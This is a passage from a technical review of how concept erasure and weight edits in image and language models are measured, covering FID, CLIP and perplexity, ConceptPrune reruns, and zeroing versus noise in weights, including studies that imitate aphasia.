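If an edit is meant to replace the target with a specific concept, the replacement is easy to measure, because the classifier that counts churches can also count barns in the same 500 pictures. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) does something similar with CLIP, reporting separate scores for the replacement, the target and other concepts.

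Chavhan and colleagues zeroed the weights that their method associated with men or with women, and measured how often the person in the picture changed gender. The success rate averaged 87 per cent over 35 professions, and in some of the failures the person had vanished. If they had only checked whether the original gender was gone, they would have counted those pictures as successes.

When the edit has no named replacement, a person or a model such as LLaVA has to judge whether each picture shows the target, another recognisable subject, or nothing recognisable. A second check is whether the picture still matches the rest of the prompt. *TILDE* pairs a yes-or-no judgement about the target with CLIP similarity to the harmless part of the prompt, so "a parachute in a garden" should still produce a garden. Both scores have to be good, because a grey blur would pass the target test without showing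 a garden.

Lu and colleagues instead tracked how what the model draws in place of the concept changes as the edit gets stronger. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of 25 pictures per concept and measured how far the average had moved from the unedited model's. The distance shows that the pictures have changed, but a picture of a barn and a blurred picture could be equally far from a picture of a church, so the researchers also had to look at the pictures.

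An edited model can also be compared with a model that never learned the concept. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) trained models without any examples of certain painting styles and then prompted them for those styles. The models produced images in a consistent but wrong style. The paper argues that an edited model should behave in the same way, and that a classifier can't test this because it only detects that the style is wrong. This standard is sensible if the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the style. It matters less if the editor has chosen a replacement, and retraining a large model for this comparison would take far more compute than the edit.

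### What else changed

The standard object test also measures how well an edit preserves other concepts, using the classifier's accuracy on the other nine classes. Its weakness is that these classes can miss damage to closely related concepts. An edit that removes churches may also ruin cathedrals but spare golf balls, which have little in common with churches. Chavhan and colleagues noticed that removing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, also removed a few related breeds, none of which is among the other nine classes.

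For general picture quality, researchers use captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, often 30,000 of them. They report the CLIP similarity between picture and caption and the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute FID, a program passes the generated pictures and a set of reference pictures through Inception-V3 and records the features from its last pooling layer. It summarises each set by the mean m of the features and their covariance C, which describes how they vary together, and computes

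FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

With a single feature, FID is (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. If the reference set has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, generated pictures with a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation give an FID of 1. So do pictures with the right mean but a standard deviation of 1. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the generated pictures are shifted or too uniform.

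FID also depends on the reference set. Chavhan and colleagues report an FID of 14.5 for unedited Stable Diffusion on COCO, while Kumar and colleagues compare each edited model's pictures with the original model's and get values between 52 and 92, so the two sets of results can't be compared. The second approach seems more useful to someone editing a model, because it measures whether the pictures changed. The COCO version measures how closely they resemble photographs, which an edit could improve by accident. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) adds that the score can vary between software libraries, and even between versions of one library.

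FID is also an unreliable guide to what people see. In *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025), 30 people compared collages from two image generators and struggled to see any meaningful difference, despite a gap in FID. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites work in which FID rated diffusion models' pictures of faces lower than people did. One possible cause is that FID uses Inception-V3, an old network trained mostly on objects and animals. But *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that the link between FID and picture quality still depended on the reference set after a newer network replaced Inception-V3. These studies looked at ordinary image generators, not edited ones, but they suggest that a rise of a point or two in FID after an edit may be invisible. A large rise is still a reason to look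 at the pictures.

CLIP similarity is little better at matching human judgement. In *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025), experts rated how well pictures matched short texts, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.17 with CLIP's score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) studied pictures that image models had edited several times in a row. Human ratings of quality fell by 44 per cent on average while the CLIP score rose slightly. That comparison is a little unfair, because CLIP similarity measures whether a picture matches its text, not whether it looks good. Combining CLIP with FID doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) tuned a mixture of the two scores on COCO, and the mixture did worse than either score alone on another set of human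 preferences.

Even accurate scores on COCO captions would be a poor measure of how an edit affects concepts closely related to its target, because they average over a wide range of subjects. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) therefore adds a separate score for related concepts, such as cameras when the edit targets guns.

For language models, the general measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

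where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. The trouble is that most tokens are easy. Suppose that in a 100-token answer an edit cuts the probability of the one decisive token from 0.5 to 0.005 and leaves the rest alone. Perplexity rises by less than 5 per cent, but the model will now almost always get the answer wrong.

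Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, measured the correlation between perplexity and task accuracy in language models whose weight matrices had been simplified to save space. It was 0.77 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, and 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The two measures can also rank edits in opposite orders. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, zeroed attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, according to two different rankings of their importance. In one model with 7 billion weights, one ranking gave accuracy on school mathematics 20.5 points lower than the other but slightly better perplexity. However, the confidence interval for the accuracy gap ran from −7.4 to 38.4 points, and in a smaller model one ranking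 did better on both measures.

Task scores are better, but their averages can also hide damage. *As easy as PIE* (2025) found that pruning language models by 20 to 50 per cent usually changed mean accuracy only a little, while accuracy fell much further on the examples where the pruned and unpruned models disagreed. Part of that difference comes from the selection, which excludes examples where the models agreed. The result still shows that a small average loss can come from a large loss on a few examples.

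### Designing a fair test

Every score should be compared with the unedited model's score. LLaVA recognised the intended style in only 31.8 per cent of unedited Flux's pictures, which corresponds to an unlearning accuracy of 68.2 per cent. Two existing weight edits that Kumar and colleagues tested on Flux scored 66.5 and 67.4 per cent. Both scores are slightly below the baseline, which suggests that the edits had no effect. Without the baseline, the same scores would suggest that the edits removed a style about two-thirds of the time.

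A second comparison is with a random edit of equal size. For zeroing, this is the random mask from the last section, and for an offset it is a random change of the same length. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtracted task vectors from a robot policy. In a first trial, this stopped the robot completing three of four target tasks. Random changes of the same size reduced success by only 25 per cent.

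Results at a single edit strength can also mislead, since one edit may look more precise than another only because it is weaker. Plotting preserved accuracy against the target score over a range of strengths allows a fairer comparison. The curve can drop abruptly. In one of Mishra's models, accuracy stayed near its original level and then fell sharply, reaching half after the loss of 40 of the 336 heads. The best strength on the curve should then be tested on new prompts. Wang and colleagues chose strengths using 20 starting positions for the robot and tested them on 20 others. In the second set, the target skills stayed suppressed, but the edits preserved the other skills less well than in the first.

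The measured effect depends partly on chance, through the starting noise of each picture and any random choices in making the edit. Using the same starting noise before and after the edit removes one source of variation, and repeating the whole procedure shows how much remains. When Mishra repeated a comparison on another 7-billion-weight model with three samples of calibration problems, the accuracy gap was −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points, any one of which would have looked like a finding on its own. The number of trials also matters, since zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of up to 16 per cent.

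Finally, the prompts should include close relatives of the target, distant concepts, and requests that never name the target. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built such a set from 79 everyday objects, each with 64 descriptions such as "small red wooden car". They generated four pictures per prompt before and after each edit, using the same random seeds. They scored the pictures with CLIP and three question-answering models, and the scores mostly agreed to within two or three percentage points, so the findings don't depend on one scoring model. After edits to remove "vehicle", six edited models still produced vehicles in 92 to 95 per cent of pictures when the prompts named a particular kind, such as a car, which a test using only the word "vehicle" would have missed.

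### Two edits with the same target score

The numbers in this table are invented. The target concept is "church" and its replacement is "barn". Each model generates 500 images from prompts for a church. Closely related concepts include castles and mosques, and distant concepts include dogs and golf balls.

| Invented example | Church | Barn | Something else | Nothing recognisable | Close relatives drawn correctly | Distant concepts drawn correctly |
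|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90% | 1% | 6% | 3% | 88% | 90% |
| Edit A | 5% | 84% | 8% | 3% | 80% | 89% |
| Edit B | 5% | 12% | 28% | 55% | 41% | 88% |
| Random edit of equal size | 86% | 1% | 8% | 5% | 84% | 87% |

A and B have equally good target scores, and the random edit shows that neither score comes merely from disturbing the weights. But A usually draws a barn, while more than half of B's pictures show nothing recognisable. B has also lost more than half of the model's ability to draw castles and mosques. A typical test set could easily miss this loss. On a set of nine distant concepts and one close relative, B's average preserved accuracy is 83.3 per cent, against 89.8 for the unedited model, which looks like modest damage.

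Combining the scores into one number makes the problem worse. Kumar and colleagues average unlearning accuracy with the mean of two preserved accuracies. If those two are for close relatives and distant concepts, A scores about 90 and B about 80, which is the right order. But the unedited model scores 49.5, and a ruined model that produces only static scores 50, because it never draws a church. *Erasing with Precision* uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, so the ruined model would get zero. Neither formula accounts for whether the model draws barns unless someone measures that and includes the result.

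## What happens when selected weights are set to zero?

Zeroing a weight only removes a term from a layer's sums, so the editor can't choose what the model produces in place of the concept. ConceptPrune reports the most complete results for image models.

### ConceptPrune's results and a rerun

Chavhan and colleagues used ConceptPrune to remove the styles of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso, Leonardo da Vinci and Dalí, one at a time. They had ChatGPT write 50 test prompts per artist, each naming a painting and its painter. Averaged over the five artists, CLIP similarity between picture and prompt fell from 42.1 to 26.9. On ordinary COCO captions, FID rose from 14.5 to 16.9 and CLIP similarity fell from 31.3 to 29.9, so the edit did some damage to unrelated pictures. Selective Amnesia, which retrains the whole denoising network, removed the styles almost as well (27.1) and did less damage, with an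 FID of 14.7 and no change in caption similarity. ConceptPrune's advantage is that it needs no training.

For nudity, the number of I2P prompts that produced a nude picture fell from 796 to 47. For objects, Chavhan and colleagues reported in their 2024 preprint that a classifier recognised the erased object in 1.8 per cent of pictures and the other nine objects in 80.4 per cent. (The ten figures behind the second average actually average 82.5, so 80.4 may be a mistake.) The final version repeats the test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, to match the rival methods, and gives 1.7 and 85.9 per cent. Neither version includes the classifier's score on pictures from the unedited model, so they don't show how much of the failure to recognise the other objects was caused by the edit.

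Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide that baseline in *Roots Beneath the Cut*. They reran ConceptPrune on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original settings and tested it on 12 objects, six of which were among the original ten.

| Measure | Chavhan and colleagues, before and after | Zhang and colleagues, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity to artist prompts | 42.1 → 26.9 | 31 → 25 |
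| COCO FID after removing a style | 14.5 → 16.9 | 18.4 → 21.5 |
| I2P prompts that produce nudity | 796 → 47 | 461 → 74 |
| Erased object recognised | no baseline → 1.8% | 93% → 8% |
| Other objects recognised | no baseline → 80.4% | 93% → 80% |

In both the preprint and the rerun, the edited model drew unrelated objects recognisably 81 per cent of the time, averaged over the six objects that both teams tested. The unedited model scored 93 per cent. That drop is a substantial side effect for a method that changes about 0.12 per cent of the weights.

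The damage also depended on which object was removed. Removing golf balls lowered the score for other objects by 5 points, while removing parachutes lowered it by 19. Those two were the best and worst cases in the preprint too, so the difference is probably not chance. One possible cause of the damage is that the reference prompts for objects name only the scene, so weights that help to draw any foreground object can end up in the mask. That can't be the full explanation, though, because the golf ball prompts have the same form.

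Removal was weaker in the rerun. Starfish still appeared in 32 per cent of pictures and spider webs in 22 per cent, neither of which was among the original ten objects. Chavhan and colleagues had chosen their settings by looking at results, so those settings may work less well on new concepts. Detections of nudity fell by 84 per cent, compared with 94 per cent in the original. The rerun started from a lower count on the same prompts, which could reflect a stricter detector or different starting noise. A stricter detector alone doesn't explain the difference, because it would also have lowered the count after the edit, which was higher than in the original.

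The results for styles differ mostly in the baseline. Both studies used 50 ChatGPT prompts per artist and reported similar scores after the edit, but the unedited model scored 42.1 in one and 31 in the other. A different version of CLIP probably doesn't explain this gap, because it would have shifted the scores after the edit too. The 42.1 is also far above the 31.3 that the same unedited model scored on COCO captions, so the real fall may be well under 15 points.

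A second score is roughly the share of prompts for which the edited model's picture matches the prompt less well than the unedited model's. It averaged 94 per cent in the original study and 82 per cent in the rerun, and for Picasso it dropped from 100 to 66. Both scores have the same weakness. If a prompt asks for Van Gogh's almond blossoms and the edited model leaves out the blossoms as well as the style, the scores improve.

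Chavhan and colleagues also checked whether removing Van Gogh's style harmed the other four painters' styles. Similarity to those painters' prompts averaged 30.2 after the edit, close to the 31 that the rerun measured for them in the unedited model, though in a different experiment. Similarity after removing each of the five styles averaged 26.5 on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 27.5 on the larger SDXL, again without a baseline.

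To remove several objects at once, they zeroed every weight that appeared in any of the objects' masks. The classifier still recognised 7 per cent of the erased objects, and COCO FID was 17.5. They warn that removing a very large number of objects may degrade the model's pictures in general. For example, twenty masks that each covered 3 per cent of the searched weights and barely overlapped would zero more than half of those weights.

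### Where the outputs go

In the published examples, a model with a painting style removed produces realistic-looking pictures without that style. This is about the best result one could hope for. A prompt for a cat in Van Gogh's style still contains the word "cat", and most of the weights used to draw cats remain.

Gender is a more surprising case because the edit produced a particular alternative that nobody had specified. Chavhan and colleagues found "male" weights by comparing prompts about men with prompts about women, and "female" weights by the reverse comparison. Zeroing either set changed the person's gender in 87 ± 12 per cent of cases, as judged by CLIP. Failures, including pictures in which the person disappeared, were more common for professions the model strongly associates with one gender, such as carpenter and secretary.

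A small example with invented numbers shows how one edit can do both. Suppose a layer outputs one number for how strongly the picture should contain a person and another for the person's gender, positive for a man and negative for a woman. The model draws a person only if the first number is above 2.

| Terms in the sum | Teacher: person | Teacher: gender | Carpenter: person | Carpenter: gender |
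|---|---|---|---|---|
| From general weights | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| From "male" weights | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| From "female" weights | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total before the edit | 5 | 1 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Total without the "male" weights | 4 | −1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The teacher becomes a woman because the general weights still produce a person and the "female" weights now determine the gender. The carpenter disappears because most of the signal for a person came through the "male" weights. Real networks are far more complicated, but this would explain why the failures cluster in strongly gendered professions.

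The reference prompts used to build the mask also influence what replaces the removed concept, even though the edit itself doesn't specify a replacement. The mask selects weights with a stronger signal for men than for women, so the edit leaves the weights that generate women intact. For Van Gogh, the reference is a plain cat, and the edited model generates roughly that. When the concept is an object, the reference is an empty scene, which gives much less guidance.

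This probably also explains why removing the English springer removed a few related breeds. The reference prompts for that edit contained no dogs, so the comparison did not protect the weights used to draw floppy ears or a spaniel's coat. When the model is prompted for another spaniel, its sums are missing the same terms, and nothing replaces them. Reference prompts that named other breeds might preserve those breeds, just as prompts about women preserved the "female" weights. But if two breeds share nearly all their weights, the mask would then contain too few to remove either one.

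### Zeroing that makes a subject appear

Zeroing weights can also add a subject to a model's pictures. In *Cones* (2023), Liu, Feng and colleagues wanted Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw one particular subject, such as a certain cat, from a few photographs of it. Developers normally fine-tune the model for this, but Liu and colleagues instead zeroed about 1.3 per cent of the weights in its attention layers. The subject then appeared when the prompt included a made-up name for it.

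They chose the weights with this result in mind. Let L be the model's error in reproducing the photographs, plus a second error that measures how well it still draws other members of the same category. If a weight w shrinks by a small fraction e, the error changes by approximately

change in L ≈ −e × w × ∂L/∂w

so shrinking the weight lowers the error whenever w × ∂L/∂w is positive. For a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.2, the product is 0.1, and shrinking the weight by a tenth lowers the error by about 0.01. For a weight of −0.5 and the same gradient, it raises the error by 0.01. The formula holds only for small changes, so the method shrinks the weights in several steps, adds up the products along the way, and zeroes the weights whose total passes a threshold.

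Zeroing the selected weights worked about as well as training. Cones scored 0.725 for similarity to the photographs. DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the whole diffusion model, scored 0.731, and Custom Diffusion, which trains a small part of it, scored 0.722. Zeroing the weights selected for a cat and those selected for a wooden pot together produced pictures containing both. In one layer, only 2.4 per cent of the selected weights belonged to both sets.

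Liu and colleagues call these weights "concept neurons" and say that they control the subject, which is true in the sense that zeroing them produces it. But the model had probably never seen that particular cat, so the weights can't have been storing it. Choosing which of millions of weights to zero may be better described as a kind of training in which each weight can only keep its value or become zero. This fits Liu and colleagues' comparison, in which training the selected weights to full precision gave results close to those from zeroing them.

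The direction of a weight's effect on a concept matters as well as its size. Some terms in a layer's sum push the picture towards the concept and others push it away. ConceptPrune's score takes absolute values, so it can also select weights that push the picture away, and zeroing those would strengthen the concept. A large score therefore doesn't guarantee that zeroing a weight will weaken the concept, though ConceptPrune's results show that its masks mostly work.

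### Zeroing in language models

The language-model counterpart is selective pruning, which deletes whole neurons by zeroing the weights that lead into and out of them. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tested it mainly by removing the ability to write computer code. In each of 50 steps, they deleted the 2 per cent of feed-forward neurons that mattered most for code relative to general text, then measured importance again. Remeasuring helps because another part of a network sometimes takes over from a deleted one.

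In the largest model tested from Meta's OPT family, with 6.7 billion weights, accuracy at predicting the next token of code had fallen by about 35 per cent when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5 per cent. When accuracy on code had fallen by about 80 per cent, accuracy on general text had fallen by 20 per cent. The deletion was therefore selective, but strong removal also considerably reduced accuracy on general text. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text, much as one dog breed was hard to separate from others.

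The type of neuron deleted also mattered, though not in every model. In a smaller OPT model, the largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on general text was 59.6 points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In a Pythia model of similar size, the gaps were 46.2 and 46.6. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, makes neurons more specialised, since OPT's feed-forward layers were trained with it and Pythia's were not. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways.

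They also used the method to reduce toxic comments. In GPT-2 Large, deleting 6.5 per cent of the attention neurons cut the share of toxic outputs from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, deleting 0.5 per cent of each type of neuron cut the toxic share from 1.5 per cent to zero. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 33.6 to 33.0 per cent. This is a weak test of side effects, because the original score was only 8.6 points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers.

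These figures show what the models stopped doing but little about what they did instead. Next-token accuracy on code also counts correct predictions of brackets, indentation and other features of form. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether the edit removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text that looks like code.

In a later study, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix at a time, in five models with about a billion weights each. They collected 112,426 responses and had another language model check them for symptoms from a test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They chose the weights at random, so the study shows the effect of zeroing weights that weren't selected for a concept.

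The most common symptoms were repetition, stock phrases and drifting off topic, each appearing in an average of 32 per cent of responses. Grammatical symptoms averaged 1 per cent. When asked to describe a boy pushing a girl, one model with a zeroed feed-forward matrix in its first layer wrote only "the", repeatedly. With a zeroed key matrix in a middle layer, it kept repeating that the boy was pushing the girl. Intact models showed many of the same faults in longer answers, so zeroing caused only some of them. Still, a language model with zeroed weights may well repeat itself or produce filler instead of a sensible alternative, much as an image model may draw nothing recognisable.

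Larger models were harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion weights, zeroing a matrix in a single layer had no detectable effect on these symptoms. When Roll and colleagues zeroed a quarter of the weights in one type of feed-forward matrix across several layers, 41 per cent of responses became repetitive, compared with 2 per cent when they did the same to key matrices. Removing a concept from a large model may therefore require edits in many layers, although the study did not test concept removal.

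### Is zero the right value?

Setting a weight to zero removes its contribution completely, which makes zero the obvious choice but not necessarily a neutral one. Pochinkov and Schoots justify using zero by observing that most neurons are close to zero most of the time and become active only for certain inputs. Deleting such a neuron changes little until one of those inputs arrives. They also found exceptions, especially in attention layers, where some neurons have two typical values or often take large values.

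Roll and colleagues tested alternatives to zeroing in Gemma 3, one of their billion-weight models. They replaced each selected weight with the average weight in its matrix, row or column. They then measured how far each method shifted the model's next-token probabilities from those of the intact model, and compared this with the shift from zeroing.

| Value put in place of the weights | Size relative to the weights removed | Typical difference from zeroing in the shift of predictions | Distance from zeroing in features of the text |
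|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the matrix | 0.2% | A factor of 1.02 | 1.37 |
| Average of the row | 2.5% | A factor of 1.17 | 2.46 |
| Average of the column | 4.9% | A factor of 1.55 | 2.70 |

Replacing weights with the matrix average is most like setting them to zero, because a matrix's positive and negative weights nearly cancel. Row and column averages are further from zero and leave an odd pattern in the weights. Replacing every weight in a matrix with its row average makes each output depend only on the sum of the inputs, while using column averages makes every output the same number.

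The last column of the table, which compares simple features of the text such as its length and variety, is less reassuring. The distance between zeroing key matrices and zeroing feed-forward matrices was 1.16, less than the distance between setting weights to zero and setting them to the matrix average. So switching from zero to the average, which is almost zero, changed these features more than zeroing a different part of the network did. One likely reason is that a language model builds on its own earlier tokens, so a tiny difference in one of them can alter everything after it.

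This experiment replaced weights with average weights. For removing a concept, it may be more useful to replace the deleted weight's contribution to the output with the average of that contribution. Suppose a weight of 0.4 receives a signal of 3 on ordinary prompts and 5 on prompts for the target concept. Zeroing the weight lowers the output by 1.2 on ordinary prompts and by 2.0 on target prompts. Adding 1.2 to the layer's bias then restores the output on ordinary prompts but leaves it 0.8 lower on target prompts.

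The correction is exact only if the signal is always 3 on ordinary prompts, but it should help whenever the signal stays near some average other than zero. If the signal is usually zero, as Pochinkov and Schoots found for most neurons, the correction is also zero and plain zeroing is enough. None of the replacement values in the Gemma test corrects for a nonzero average signal, because they depend only on the weights, not on the signals that reach them.

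### Giving the concept its own dimension

In all these experiments, the editor has to work with whatever arrangement of concepts training produced. *Sparse Concept Anchoring* instead trains a small model so that one dimension (one position in the list of numbers passed between layers) holds only the target concept. An editor can then remove the concept by zeroing the weights that multiply this dimension's value, without needing scores to find them.

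An example with three concepts and invented numbers shows the difference. In the first arrangement, the target concept has its own dimension, while in the second, all three concepts share two dimensions. In both cases, the edit zeroes every weight that multiplies the value in the first dimension, which has the same effect on the next layer as setting that value to zero.

| Concept | Separate dimension, before and after | Shared dimensions, before and after |
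|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 0, 0) → (0, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) → (0, 0.6) |
| Close relative | (0, 0.6, 0.8) → unchanged | (0.6, 0.8) → (0, 0.8) |
| Distant concept | (0, 0, 1) → unchanged | (0, 1) → unchanged |

If the target has its own dimension, zeroing removes it completely and leaves the other two concepts unchanged. If the concepts share dimensions, zeroing removes only part of the target and damages the closely related concept. It also leaves all three concepts pointing in the same direction and differing only in strength, so when a user requests the target, the next layer receives a weaker version of the distant concept. The model may then draw the distant concept, although nobody chose it as the replacement.

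Giving the target its own dimension therefore prevents side effects, at least for concepts that don't depend on the target. If the target were the colour red, a prompt for orange or purple might still use its dimension, and zeroing it would then affect the output. A separate dimension also doesn't determine what appears in place of the target. The next layer receives zeros where the target used to be, so its output depends on its bias and the rest of the prompt. The larger obstacle is that someone has to choose the target before training, whereas in a finished model such as Stable Diffusion, concepts usually share dimensions.

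## What happens when noise is added to weights or put in their place?

An editor applies noise to a weight by drawing a random number, using it to change the weight, and saving the result. This happens only once, so the edited model is no more random than the original. This noise is separate from the random image that a diffusion model starts from. How well noise removes a concept depends largely on how much of the old weight it leaves in place.

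### What remains of the old weight

Additive noise adds a random number to the old weight, while replacement noise discards the old weight entirely. Another option is proportional noise, which changes a weight w to w(1 + e), where e is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation s. Large weights therefore tend to change more than small ones, and a weight of zero stays at zero.

Suppose two weights, 0.5 and 0.01, each receive a signal of 4. They contribute these terms to the layer's output:

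| Edit | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 |
| Additive noise, s = 0.1 | 2.0, give or take 0.4 | 0.04, give or take 0.4 |
| Proportional noise, s = 1.1 | 2.0, give or take 2.2 | 0.04, give or take 0.044 |
| Replacement noise, s = 0.1 | 0, give or take 0.4 | 0, give or take 0.4 |

Noise can damage a whole layer's output much less than it damages a single weight, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a layer multiplies each of 100 weights of 0.5 by an input of 4 and adds the results, for a total of 200. Proportional noise with s = 1.1 leaves the total at 200, give or take 22, even though it reverses the sign of about 18 of the weights. Replacement noise with s = 0.1 changes the total to 0, give or take 4.

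Adding noise to weights, rather than replacing them with it, can greatly distort individual weights and still leave most of a concept's signal intact, provided that the signal comes from many weights contributing in the same direction. The same noise can obscure a signal that is a small difference between large positive and negative terms.

### Refilling zeroed weights

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison with zeroing. They reran ConceptPrune to remove 12 objects from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then filled the zeroed weights with random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero to hide which weights the edit had changed. This is replacement noise, since the old values were already gone. They tried six noise settings and measured how often a classifier still recognised the erased object.

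| Erased object | Zeroed | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 8% | 8% | 9% | 10% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Starfish | 32% | 32% | 30% | 27% | 25% | 20% | 14% |
| Spider web | 22% | 22% | 25% | 27% | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Golf ball | 16% | 16% | 17% | 18% | 18% | 15% | 0% |
| Chain saw | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Noise up to 10⁻² made little difference to the average, but it changed the results for some objects in opposite directions. Starfish became steadily rarer as the noise grew, while chain saws, which zeroing had removed completely, reappeared in a few pictures. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across repeated draws of the noise, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

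The fall to 2 per cent at 10⁻¹ probably happened because the classifier couldn't find golf balls in ruined pictures, not because the edit removed them better. Zhang and colleagues also tested the golf ball edit on other objects and found that strong noise degraded the model's performance in general. They report the effect on other objects only for this edit, so the damage could begin at a different noise level for the other eleven.

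It isn't clear how large the noise was. The table of results for all 12 objects labels the settings as standard deviations, but the main text and a graph label the same numbers as variances. If they are variances, the standard deviations are their square roots, which run from 0.001 to 0.32.

The scores don't show clearly whether the noise levels are standard deviations or variances. At 10⁻⁶, all 12 objects scored exactly the same as after zeroing, which fits a standard deviation of one millionth better than one of a thousandth. But at 10⁻⁵, the score for spider webs was 3 points higher, which would be odd if the standard deviation were only a hundred-thousandth. The strongest noise that left the average roughly unchanged therefore had a standard deviation of either 0.01 or 0.1, a tenfold difference that matters to anyone who wants to copy the method.

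Increasing the noise a hundredfold can take its effect from negligible to ruinous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the mask covers 100 of the weights behind one output, and each receives a signal of about 2. The shift in the output has a standard deviation of s times the length of the vector of those signals, which is about 20. Noise with s = 0.001 typically moves the output by 0.02, s = 0.01 moves it by 0.2, and s = 0.1 moves it by 2. If the output is normally around 1, the first shift is negligible and the last is larger than the output.

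These results suggest that discarding the old values removed the objects and that the noise contributed little. The weights apparently don't have to be exactly zero, since small random numbers work about as well. A further test could add the same noise to the same weights without zeroing them first. If the objects survived, that would confirm that removing them depends on discarding the old values.

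### Imitating aphasia

Two studies from 2026 used proportional noise on a much larger scale, but to imitate aphasia rather than to remove a concept. Roll and colleagues had the same aim when they zeroed weights. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA name pictures from a standard clinical test, using only the 158 out of 175 that the intact model named correctly.

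They disturbed one of the 40 layers in LLaVA's language model at a time. They randomly picked 10 to 100 per cent of the 5,120 positions in the list of numbers passing through that layer, and applied noise to every weight attached to those positions. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.0, so 18 to 31 per cent of the affected weights changed sign.

The share of correct names fell gradually from 96.5 per cent to 0.6 per cent as the noise grew and spread to more positions. The first mistakes were often related words, such as "corn" for peas or "pencil" for a pen. Under stronger noise, the output for a tractor was "Ideas" in one version of the model and "sassd" in another. Accuracy averaged 20.2 per cent with noise in the first layer and 71.9 per cent with noise in the last, probably because an early error passes through every later layer.

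In a supplement, Yang and colleagues compared noise with zeroing by how well each method reproduced the errors of 81 patients. For each patient they counted seven kinds of response, such as correct names, related words and invented words, and looked for a setting that matched at least six of the seven counts within a set tolerance. They then repeated the search with different random choices of positions.

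| Edit | Repeats | Patients matched | Variation between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10 | 99.9% | 5.3% |
| Zeroing, first version | 6 | 84.6% | 9.5% |
| Zeroing, second version | 9 | 91.1% | 23.6% |

The last column is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Yang and colleagues conclude that the effect of noise depends little on which weights it is added to, whereas zeroing can remove vital weights in one draw and redundant ones in the next. This is plausible because adding noise keeps part of every original weight.

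Three problems weaken these figures as evidence. The two versions of zeroing differ only in their implementation, but one varies more than twice as much as the other, so something other than the choice between noise and zeroing affects this measure. The means and standard deviations in the same supplement give 7.7 and 19.1 per cent for zeroing, not 9.5 and 23.6, although noise still varies least. The worst repeat for noise matched 74 of the 81 patients, which is incompatible with an average of 99.9 per cent over ten repeats.

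The search probably favoured noise as well. Noise has a strength setting that zeroing lacks, so there were about ten times as many different noise lesions to choose from. With more candidates, a close match is more likely and the best match varies less between repeats. The supplement describes the noise as added to the weights, while the main paper describes it as proportional.

In a follow-up, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same pictures are difficult for the model and the patients. They compared LLaVA with 88 patients on all 175 pictures, using 50 random draws at each setting and about 37 million naming attempts. The correlation between the model's and the patients' rates of correct naming was 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It stayed between 0.488 and 0.508 across the 50 draws, which is better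 evidence than the supplement's that the choice of positions matters little. Four other models, each with 7 billion weights, gave correlations of 0.21 to 0.27.

That consistency is discouraging for someone who wants to remove a particular concept. If the same pictures fail whichever positions receive the noise, then untargeted noise mostly removes whatever the model was least sure of, and without a mask the editor has little control over what is lost. In the first study, Yang and colleagues restricted the noise to the positions most active during naming, and the results matched patients about as well as those from adding noise across the whole layer. This doesn't show that a mask is useless, because matching patients is a different goal from sparing other abilities.

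In the follow-up, the model's most common error for at least 162 of the 175 pictures was to give no valid name. Related words such as "corn" appear mainly while the damage is still moderate.

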